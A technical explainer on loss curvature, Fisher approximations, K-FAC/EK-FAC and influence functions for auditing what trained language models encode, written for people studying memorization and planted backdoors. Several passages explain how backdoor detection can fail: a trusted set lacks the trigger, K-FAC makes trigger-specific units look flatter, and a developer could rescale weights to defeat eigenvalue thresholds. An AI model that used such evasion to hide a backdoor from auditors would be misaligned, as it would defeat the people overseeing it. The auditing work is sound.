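# Using loss curvature and influence functions to audit what trained weights encode

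## What does the curvature of the loss say about trained weights?

The curvature of a neural network's loss describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values. Researchers measure it with second derivatives, and some now use it to audit trained models, which means finding out what training has left in them. An auditor may want to know which training examples caused a behaviour, which changes to the weights would remove it, or whether the weights hold memorized text or a response somebody planted.

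The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss L is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The gradient g lists the first derivatives of L, one for each weight. The Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so people use approximations such as K-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

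Write θ for the trained weights and δ for a small change to them. The second-order expansion of the loss is then

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out and the Hessian H alone determines how a small change in the weights affects the loss. An eigenvector v of H is a direction that H only scales, so Hv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If v has length one, a step of length t along it changes the loss by ½λt². The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so any step can be split into parts along them, and the parts' effects on the loss add up. A direction is called sharp if its eigenvalue is large and flat if its eigenvalue is near zero. If the eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in that direction.

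As an example, a model with two weights, a and b, might have the loss L = ½(100a² + 0.01b²), with its minimum at a = b = 0. The eigenvectors of the Hessian lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. Moving a by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by 0.1 raises it by 0.00005, ten thousand times less. b would have to move by 10 to raise the loss by 0.5.

The direction b may still affect what the model does. The loss is an average over examples, so its Hessian is the average of the per-example Hessians. Suppose that one input in a million has a loss with curvature 10,000 along b and that the losses on the other inputs do not depend on b. The average curvature along b is then 0.01, as above. The eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't show whether a flat direction is unused or carries a behaviour that the chosen examples rarely require.

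The measured curvature therefore depends heavily on the examples used, and an eigenvalue means little unless the data are reported with it. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, held the weights of image classifiers fixed and changed only the pictures over which they averaged the loss. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 203 on pictures of the kind they were trained on. It rose to 1,228 on pictures of similar but unfamiliar objects and to 3,417 on digits, textures and scenes.

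Trained weights do not sit exactly at a minimum. In *Can Hessian-Based Insights Support Fault Diagnosis in Attention-based Models?*, Jahan and Rahman (2025) computed the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, for single layers of three small models. The trace was −5.72 in the word-level attention of a document classifier and −2.24 in one attention projection of DistilBERT, a compact language model. A negative trace requires at least one negative eigenvalue, so it is only roughly right to picture the weights at the bottom of a bowl.

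### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher

Negative eigenvalues are awkward for any method that has to invert the Hessian, and most methods replace it with a related matrix that has none. The replacement comes from the chain rule. The weights determine the network's outputs f (for a classifier, the raw scores before they become probabilities), and the outputs determine the loss. Differentiating twice gives, for each example,

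H = JᵀAJ + Σₘ rₘ∇²fₘ,

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, A is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and r is its first derivative. For squared error r is just the prediction minus the target, which is why people call it the residual. The first term, averaged over the examples, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It treats the network as if its outputs were linear in the weights, and with the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues.

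The gap between the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian depends on the size of the second term. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds this gap by the size of the residuals multiplied by a constant for how strongly the network's outputs curve as the weights change. The gap disappears when the network fits every example perfectly. Language models don't fit most text perfectly because the next word is seldom certain, so for them the Gauss-Newton matrix remains an approximation even at the end of training.

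To compute the Fisher information matrix, one draws a label for each input from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher is the average of these products over labels and inputs. Kunstner and colleagues explain that it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error and for cross-entropy over a set of classes, so an auditor of a language model can treat the two as the same matrix.

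The empirical Fisher uses the same formula, but with the true labels from the data instead of labels drawn from the model. A model with a single weight w shows how this change can cause problems. The model outputs yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and yes is the correct answer.

- The Hessian of −log p is p(1 − p).
- The Fisher averages two cases: the model draws yes with probability p, which gives a squared gradient of (1 − p)², or no with probability 1 − p, which gives p². The average is again p(1 − p).
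- The empirical Fisher takes the first case only, and gives (1 − p)².

At p = 0.5, the Hessian, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher all equal 0.25. At p = 0.99, the Hessian and the Fisher are 0.0099, but the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of 99.

The empirical Fisher matches the true one only if the model's predicted probabilities match the real frequencies and there is enough data for the size of the model. Good accuracy does not guarantee this. In a set of toy classification problems, Kunstner and colleagues got at least 85% accuracy in the cases where the two matrices disagreed badly and 73% in the case where they agreed. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical version as considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. People still use it mostly for convenience, although sampling one label from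 the model for each example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with about the same amount of computation. This matters for auditing because the empirical Fisher's error is greatest on examples the model predicts with near certainty, including passages it has memorized.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning papers call the Fisher, and some machine-learning papers use "Fisher" for the version computed with true labels.

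### The spectrum of a trained network

The full set of the Hessian's eigenvalues is called its spectrum. In trained networks, most eigenvalues tend to be near zero, while a few are large and separated from the rest. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun (2016) computed spectra before and after training and found the matrix very singular, meaning that the loss had practically no curvature in many directions. Sagun proposed that the eigenvalues near zero reflect how many more weights the network has than it needs, while the large ones reflect the data.

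In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to sort points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters. They found that the number of large Hessian eigenvalues matched the number of clusters exactly. They also gave a counting argument for the zero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix. When the network has one output, each example adds a single direction to this matrix, so if there are more weights than examples, the matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue for each extra weight.

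These networks had only thousands of weights, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) called it highly unclear whether the pattern would hold in networks with tens or hundreds of millions. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated whole spectra for image classifiers with more than ten million weights. Many of the earlier observations held, but some did not. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but vanished within the first 1% of training steps. The isolated large eigenvalues appeared quickly in networks without batch normalization, a common layer that rescales signals by their average and spread over a batch of examples. They were almost absent in networks with it, so the mass of eigenvalues near zero seems to be the more robust part of the pattern.

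In the most recent confirmation, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) found the mass near zero and the outliers in three-layer networks. Arjevani pointed out that the mass remains when the examples far outnumber the weights, a case the counting argument can't explain, and proposed symmetry as the explanation instead. In this account, a slightly altered setting close to the trained network (with a different architecture, for example, or data distribution) has a highly symmetric Hessian, and the symmetry forces many of its eigenvalues to be zero and others to coincide. Returning to the original setting breaks the symmetry and splits a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes, into k − 1 separate outliers. Arjevani analyzes small networks in detail but only sketches the analysis for larger architectures such as transformers, the design behind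 today's language models.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, saw clear outlying eigenvalues in a Pythia model, an open model with 160 million weights whose training text is public. Their method compares gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. The outliers stood out when the distance between the settings was 0.0001 to 0.001, but at distances ten times below or above that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. That spectrum ignores all curvature between layers, though, and it describes changes to each weight matrix's singular values (the strengths of its main components) rather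 than to individual weights.

Granziol and Juarev then examined OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found extremely large negative eigenvalues on a sample of Wikipedia text. They took this as a sign that the model had not memorized the sample, since there were still steep ways to lower its loss. They called the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. This caution seems right, because there is no reason to expect the weights to be near a minimum on text that may not resemble the training data.

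### The same function with a different curvature

If we measure b in the two-weight example in units 100 times larger, so that b = 100c, the loss becomes ½(100a² + 100c²). The model still computes the same function, but the loss no longer has a flat direction.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the curvature can change without the network's outputs changing, even when the weights are measured in the same units throughout. The argument concerns networks built from rectifiers, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. If you multiply the weights going into a rectifier by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input.

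The smallest such network has one input weight, w₁, and one output weight, w₂. If it is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the fit is perfect and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. More extreme rescaling can make the nonzero eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues proved that in deeper networks, a single rescaling can make nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues large at once. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

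The eigenvalue of 0 in this example belongs to the direction in which w₁ grows while w₂ shrinks to compensate, so it reflects how the network stores the function and carries no information about the data. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point for rescalings in general. Some of the eigenvalues near zero in a real spectrum must come from this source. Before handing over a network, a developer with something to hide could also rescale it without changing its performance, so any fixed threshold on the raw eigenvalues is easy to defeat.

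Several papers have responded by trying to define sharpness so that rescaling the weights does not change it. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured the largest rise in the loss when each weight could move in proportion to its size. They proved that this adaptive sharpness stays the same under rescaling. Across networks trained with different settings, its rank correlation with the generalization gap (the loss on new data minus the loss on training data) was 0.636, compared with 0.174 for ordinary sharpness.

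Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, keep the ordinary Hessian but divide it by a metric, a matrix that defines the unit of distance between weights. In the example with new units, the curvature along c is 100, but one unit of c is 100 old units long, so its squared length is 10,000, and 100/10,000 gives back the old 0.01. This corrects for changes of units but not for the rescalings of Dinh and colleagues, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to later work. Someone also still has to choose the metric. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes the Fisher as the metric, but in a network with more weights than it needs, the Fisher has zero eigenvalues and must be modified before it can be a proper metric. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) instead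 defines flatness only after removing every direction that leaves the function unchanged.

A well-defined curvature measure may still fail to predict how a network behaves. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several forms of adaptive sharpness on modern networks, mostly transformers, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated instead with training choices such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training set. Using an eigenvalue as evidence of recall or a planted behaviour therefore requires separate evidence that they are linked.

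Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if a training example had more or less weight. In principle, a change of units doesn't affect them, because they multiply two gradients by the inverse Hessian and the change cancels out. Suppose both gradients along b are 0.02 and the curvature is 0.01. The product is 0.02²/0.01 = 0.04. In the new units the gradients are 2 and the curvature is 100, and 2²/100 is again 0.04. In practice, people add a small positive number to every eigenvalue so that they can invert the Hessian, which is called damping. With a damping of 1, the two results become about 0.0004 and 0.04, a hundredfold difference that comes from the units alone.

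### What an auditor holds

These calculations all need gradients, which can't be computed without the weights, so an auditor can't do them through a chat window. An auditor who has the weights may also have any of three other things: the training data, a clean reference model known to lack the suspected behaviour, and a trusted set, which is a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally.

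| Task | Training data | Clean reference model | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the spectrum | a representative sample | no | no |
| Tracing a behaviour with influence functions | the candidate examples, and a sample for the curvature | no | no |
| Separating recall from general ability | a representative sample | no | no |
| Detecting a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) | helpful, but often missing | helpful | usually |

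Training data is the hardest of these to replace. With an open-weight model such as OpenAI's, an outsider has all the weights but must guess at the data. An auditor can use public text instead to estimate average curvature, though this introduces the distortion that Park and colleagues measured. Influence functions still require the original training data, because they can only score examples that the auditor has.

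A reference model is most useful when it shares a starting point with the audited model, for instance when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Two networks trained from different random initial weights may compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, in which case comparing them weight by weight is uninformative.

A trusted set is much easier to obtain, since a few hundred ordinary inputs may be enough. But ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger. If a backdoor does not change the model's behaviour on them, the loss averaged over them can be as flat along the backdoor's direction as it was along b.

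## How is curvature estimated in a model with billions of weights?

OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, contains weight matrices of size 4,096 by 11,008. One such matrix has 45 million entries, so the block of the Hessian that covers it has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries and would take up 8 petabytes at four bytes per entry. K-FAC instead stores two matrices with about 138 million entries in total, which take up roughly half a gigabyte.

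Some methods compute the Hessian's product with chosen vectors without storing the full matrix. Others, including K-FAC, replace the Hessian with an approximation small enough to store and invert.

### Hessian-vector products

For a direction v in weight space, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. It has one number for each weight, so it takes no more memory than a gradient. The dot product gᵀv of the gradient g with v is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives exactly Hv. A backward pass is the calculation that normally produces a gradient, and *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that computing Hv takes two. For an image classifier with 23 million weights, one product over 128 images took about 5 seconds on an Apple processor.

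In the two-weight example with L = ½(100a² + 0.01b²), the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) gives Hv = (60, 0.008), so the curvature along v is vᵀHv = 36.0064. An auditor who suspects a particular direction can measure its curvature with one Hessian-vector product, however large the model is.

Very large models spread their weights over many GPUs, which makes differentiating the loss twice awkward. Granziol and Juarev instead compute the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv, then divide the difference by 2ε to approximate the Hessian-vector product. Each GPU shifts its own share of the weights, and each product takes about as much compute as two ordinary gradients. On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

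If the step ε is too large, the higher derivatives of the loss distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate because the two gradients are nearly equal. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best achievable error is typically around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. An error of 10⁻² is as large as the eigenvalue of b in the example, so 16-bit gradients may be too imprecise to measure flat directions.

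### The trace, the diagonal and the largest eigenvalues

Hutchinson's estimator uses random vectors to estimate the trace of H. It sets each entry of a vector v to +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes vᵀHv, which is the sum of vᵢvⱼHᵢⱼ over all pairs of weights. The diagonal terms sum to the trace because vᵢ² is always 1, while the off-diagonal terms average to zero over many vectors because vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Multiplying v and Hv entry by entry, without summing the products, estimates each diagonal entry of H instead.

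Suppose H has the rows (50, 49) and (49, 50), so that its eigenvalues are 99 and 1.

- With v = (1, 1), Hv is (99, 99). The trace estimate is 198 and the diagonal estimate is (99, 99).
- With v = (1, −1), Hv is (1, −1). The trace estimate is 2 and the diagonal estimate is (1, 1).

The averages are 100 for the trace and (50, 50) for the diagonal. Both are correct, although each single estimate of the trace was off by 98. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of vectors. A diagonal approximation also discards every interaction between weights, so someone who saw only (50, 50) would think the curvature was 50 in every direction and would miss both the sharp direction and the flat one.

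The Lanczos method finds the eigenvalues at the two ends of the spectrum. It exploits the fact that multiplying a vector by H repeatedly stretches the parts along sharp directions the most. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) sets out the version that most people use:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length one and compute Hq₁.
2. Record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Subtract from Hq₁ its components along every q found so far, and record the length β₁ of the remainder.
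3. Rescale the remainder to length one, call it q₂, and repeat.

After m steps, the α's form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix, and the β's fill the diagonals directly above and below it. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. *WinQ* (2026) describes estimating the whole spectrum by repeating the procedure from several random starting vectors and combining the results as Hutchinson's estimator does. Nearly all the computation is in the Hessian-vector products. Granziol and Juarev found that the other steps added less than 2%.

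The subtraction in step 2 takes a lot of memory, since each earlier q is as long as the full list of weights. Without it, rounding errors produce "ghosts", which are repeats of eigenvalues the method has already found. For OpenAI's model with 120 billion weights, Granziol and Juarev skipped the full subtraction and ran only ten steps, too few in their view for ghosts to matter. But ten steps from one starting vector give only ten values to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. A plot like this can show that the extremes exist, but it can't pick out individual flat directions, so Lanczos is a poor tool for finding a behaviour encoded in one of them. The amount of data seems less of a problem, since using thirty times as much text barely changed the spectrum of a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

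### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give s = Wx. For each input to the network, K-FAC draws a label from the model's own predictions and computes u, the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to s. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is uᵢxⱼ, so the gradient for the whole matrix is uxᵀ. The 15,104 entries of u and x together determine all 45 million entries of this gradient.

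The Fisher's entry for a pair of weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of uᵢuₖxⱼxₗ. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

avg(uᵢuₖxⱼxₗ) ≈ avg(uᵢuₖ) · avg(xⱼxₗ).

The first set of averages forms a matrix G, with 11,008 rows and columns in the example, and the second forms a matrix A with 4,096. (This A has nothing to do with the A in the Gauss-Newton formula.) In matrix form,

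F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where the Kronecker product ⊗ builds a large matrix by replacing each entry of G with that entry times the whole of A. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, compare two ways to compute G. The exact way needs a backward pass for every output of the network on every example, while the random way usually needs only one per example. A language model has an output for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000, so in practice only the random way is affordable.

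The formula assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC also sets all curvature between different layers to zero, so the matrix for the whole model consists of one block per layer. The factorization is exact for a single example and for deep linear networks with squared error, as *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) points out, but language models satisfy neither condition.

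They also require an assumption about tokens, because the gradient for W is a sum of uxᵀ over the tokens in a sequence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) computed G and A as if the tokens were independent. If 512 tokens all contributed the same gradient, the true curvature would be 512 times the estimate.

K-FAC's assumption that inputs and gradients are independent can fail badly for rare behaviours. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input x and gradient u are both 1 on one example in a thousand and zero on the rest. The true Fisher is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies avg(u²) = 0.001 by avg(x²) = 0.001 and gets 0.000001. A unit that responds only to a particular passage, or to the trigger of a backdoor, could behave much like this, and K-FAC would make its weights look a thousand times flatter than they are.

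EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. The eigenvectors of G ⊗ A are products of the eigenvectors of G and A, and likewise for the eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along that eigenvector. In the one-weight example, this restores the correct 0.001. Grosse and colleagues used gradients summed over whole sequences for this step, so the corrected eigenvalues also account for links between tokens.

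EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it still misses interactions within a layer if the layer's true sharp and flat directions are not Kronecker products. Like K-FAC, it ignores curvature between layers. It also needs more memory than K-FAC. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues come to 183 million numbers, about four times as many as the weights.

### Multiplying by the inverse

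Influence functions require computing (F + λI)⁻¹v, where F is the curvature matrix, λ is the damping and v is a gradient. The older approach builds this product from Hessian-vector products. For a number c between 0 and 1, 1/c = 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, and the same series works for the damped matrix if it is scaled so that its eigenvalues are below 1. In LiSSA, a widely used version, each further term requires one Hessian-vector product on a small batch of data.

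The series converges slowly along flat directions. In the two-weight example without damping, α has to stay below 0.01 because the largest eigenvalue is 100. Each step then closes only 0.01% of the remaining gap along b, so after 1,000 steps the estimate of 1/0.01 is about 9.5 instead of 100. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping LiSSA after J steps is roughly the same as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. Here that would be 0.1, ten times the eigenvalue of b, so stopping early applies heavy damping, perhaps without the user knowing it.

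K-FAC needs no series. If one arranges v as a matrix V with the same shape as W, then (G ⊗ A)⁻¹v is simply G⁻¹VA⁻¹, which involves only the two small inverses. With EK-FAC and damping, there are three steps, where the columns of Q_G and Q_A are the eigenvectors of G and A:

1. Rotate V into the eigenvectors by computing Q_GᵀVQ_A.
2. Divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ.
3. Rotate back by multiplying with Q_G on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

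For the example matrix, this takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, which a data-centre GPU can do in well under a second. The eigenvectors only have to be computed once per model and can then be reused for every query (an output that someone wants to trace).

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in models with up to 52 billion weights and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They covered only the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and treated all other weights, including those in the attention layers, as fixed. For their largest models, they also split the matrices within each layer into smaller blocks to save memory, which discards further interactions. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to trace the answers of a fine-tuned model, dolly-v2-3b, back to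 the text of its original training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids computing the inverse by sampling weights near the trained ones.

### Storing compressed gradients

Once the inverse takes little compute, the most compute goes to calculating a gradient for every training example to be compared with the query. Grosse and colleagues note that doing this for the whole training corpus would take as much compute as the original training. They kept compressed query gradients in memory so that many queries could share the work, but each new batch of queries requires calculating all the training gradients again.

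A second family of methods computes the training gradients once and stores a compressed copy. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. That random matrix is enormous for a large model, so LoGRA and TrackStar keep each layer's gradient as a matrix and multiply it by a small random matrix on each side. If both dimensions shrink by a factor of 128, the 4,096 by 11,008 gradient becomes a 32 by 86 matrix with 2,752 entries.

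Keeping more entries gives better attributions (estimates of how much each training example contributed) but takes more storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) improves this tradeoff. It shrinks each dimension by a factor of only 16, which leaves a 256 by 688 matrix, and then approximates that matrix as one column times one row, so it stores only 944 numbers. For the curvature, it keeps the directions along which the training gradients are largest, 256 per layer in OLMo-3-7B. It gives all other directions the same curvature, equal to the damping, so it loses the differences between flat directions.

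Li and colleagues scored the methods on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, by retraining it on 100 random halves of the data. Their score, the linear datamodelling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between the retrained models' outputs and the outputs predicted from the attributions. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so they trained those for one more step on the examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the traced answer rose. They call this the tail-patch score.

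| Model | Method | Stored data | Time per batch of queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | LDS 0.394 |
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF, small | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | LDS 0.207 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | tail-patch 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 470 s | tail-patch 0.99% |
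| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 36 s | tail-patch 0.50% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | tail-patch 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | tail-patch 0.39% |

A batch was 487 queries for GPT-2 small and 1,000 for the others. These times exclude the first pass over the training data, which took about 70 hours for OLMo-3-7B and 180 to 200 hours for Apertus-70B. Both runs covered only fine-tuning data, with 2.2 million and 3.8 million examples respectively. The pretraining text of such models is far larger, and nobody has yet shown that LoRIF works on it.

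Compressing a projected gradient to one column times one row loses much of it. In the MLP layers of OLMo-3-7B, the compressed version captured only 31% of the gradient's squared size, against 55% in Apertus-70B. On GPT-2 small, this step cut storage from 2,298 to 16.6 GiB but lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. It may suit other kinds of model even less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that for diffusion models, which generate images, storing gradients at lower numerical precision worked much better than approximating them with a few rows and columns.

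Li and colleagues call their curvature matrix a Gauss-Newton approximation, but they build it from gradients on the real training labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher. This is a problem for auditing memorized text because the empirical Fisher is least accurate on passages that the model predicts with near certainty.

### Does a better Hessian give better attributions?

Using some curvature is clearly better than using none. Li and colleagues scored GPT-2 small with plain dot products between projected gradients and got an LDS of 0.058. LoGRA, which adds curvature to gradients projected to the same size, reached 0.312.

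Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether more accurate curvature approximations still improve attributions. They used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained them on 8 by 8 pixel images of digits, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. Closer approximations generally gave better attributions. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

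They also measured how much each approximation step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total loss in attribution quality. In networks with eight layers after 1,000 passes over the data, ignoring the links between layers accounted for only 8% of the error in the inverse but 47% of the loss in attribution quality. Replacing EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's accounted for 41% of the error and 39% of the loss. After only ten passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the loss but less than 4% of the error. Evidently, a small error in the inverse can greatly reduce attribution quality, depending on where the error falls. The result after ten passes may be more relevant to language models, which never fit most of their training text closely.

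Granziol and Juarev measured the links between layers in language models. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then set the vector to zero outside one layer, multiplied again, and compared the two results within that layer. The results would be identical if the layers were unconnected. The average relative error was 0.94 in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.21 in a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights. Always estimating zero would give an error of 1, so the layer-by-layer version was only slightly better than that for Qwen and was worse for DeepSeek.

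This result is a warning about K-FAC and EK-FAC, but it probably overstates the harm to influence scores. The test used a random vector, which spreads over all 28 layers of the Qwen model, so the links from 27 of them add up. Influence functions use gradients, which are far from random. The test also used the full Hessian, including the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. Hong and colleagues explain that this term lies entirely between layers in networks of rectifiers, so some of the measured error may come from curvature that K-FAC was not designed to capture.

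ASTRA, a method from Wang and colleagues, restores the links that EK-FAC leaves out. It takes the EK-FAC answer as a first guess z. Each step then uses a curvature-vector product over all layers to compute the remaining error v − (F + λI)z, multiplies that error by the EK-FAC inverse, and adds a fraction of the result to z. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, while LiSSA can need thousands. It beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. For an image classifier, with scores averaged over several trained copies, the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

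They also tested which directions mattered, using networks trained on small pictures of digits and clothing. Keeping only the sharper directions made the attributions markedly worse, so an approximation that gets the large eigenvalues right can still give poor attributions. LoRIF shows the same tendency. On GPT-2 small, without the column-and-row compression, keeping 16,384 directions of curvature instead of 4,096 raised the LDS from 0.353 to 0.388.

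The largest language model Wang and colleagues tested was GPT-2, and even at that size they had to fine-tune 1,000 models to get the ground truth. Better curvature estimates would probably also improve attributions in models with billions of weights, but the retraining needed to check this has so far been too expensive.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
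| Hessian-vector product | how the gradient changes along one chosen direction | about two gradient computations | 120 billion weights |
| Hutchinson's estimator | the trace or the diagonal | one Hessian-vector product per random vector | 120 billion, as part of a Lanczos spectrum |
| Lanczos | the extreme eigenvalues, or a rough spectrum | one Hessian-vector product per step | 120 billion, with ten steps |
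| EK-FAC | the inverse curvature, layer by layer | one fit per model, then new training gradients for each batch of queries | 52 billion, MLP weights only |
| ASTRA | the inverse curvature, including links between layers | EK-FAC plus up to a few hundred curvature-vector products per query | GPT-2 |
| LoGRA | influence from projected gradients | 180 hours to build the index, then 18 minutes per 1,000 queries | 70 billion, fine-tuning data only |
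| LoRIF | influence from projected gradients in low-rank form | 186 to 200 hours to build the index, then 4 to 14 minutes per 1,000 queries | 70 billion, fine-tuning data only |

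## How does an influence function link a behaviour to training data?

The most direct way to find out whether a training document caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without the document and see what changes. That change is the document's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every document would take one training run per document. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the trained model, using two gradients and the inverse of the Hessian.

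Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how strongly an estimate depends on single observations. Frank Hampel published the influence curve in 1974, and from 1977 Dennis Cook developed related measures for finding the observations that most affect a linear regression. This early work dealt with small problems, such as one with 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made the calculation practical for larger models by using Hessian-vector products.

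### Deriving the formula

The auditor first needs an observable φ, a number that stands for the behaviour and is differentiable with respect to the weights θ. For a language model, φ is usually the loss on one answer to a prompt. The loss on a single training example is ℓ(θ), and the average loss over all n training examples is L(θ). At the minimum of L, the gradient ∇L is zero.

Now give the example a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimize L(θ) + εℓ(θ), and the solution θ(ε) has to satisfy

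∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ.

By the chain rule, the observable changes at the rate

dφ/dε = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

Each example has weight 1/n in the average training loss, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the observable φ is then (1/n)∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. If φ is the loss on an answer, a positive value means removing the example would make the answer less likely. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇φ once for each query, so scoring each training example then takes only its gradient and a dot product.

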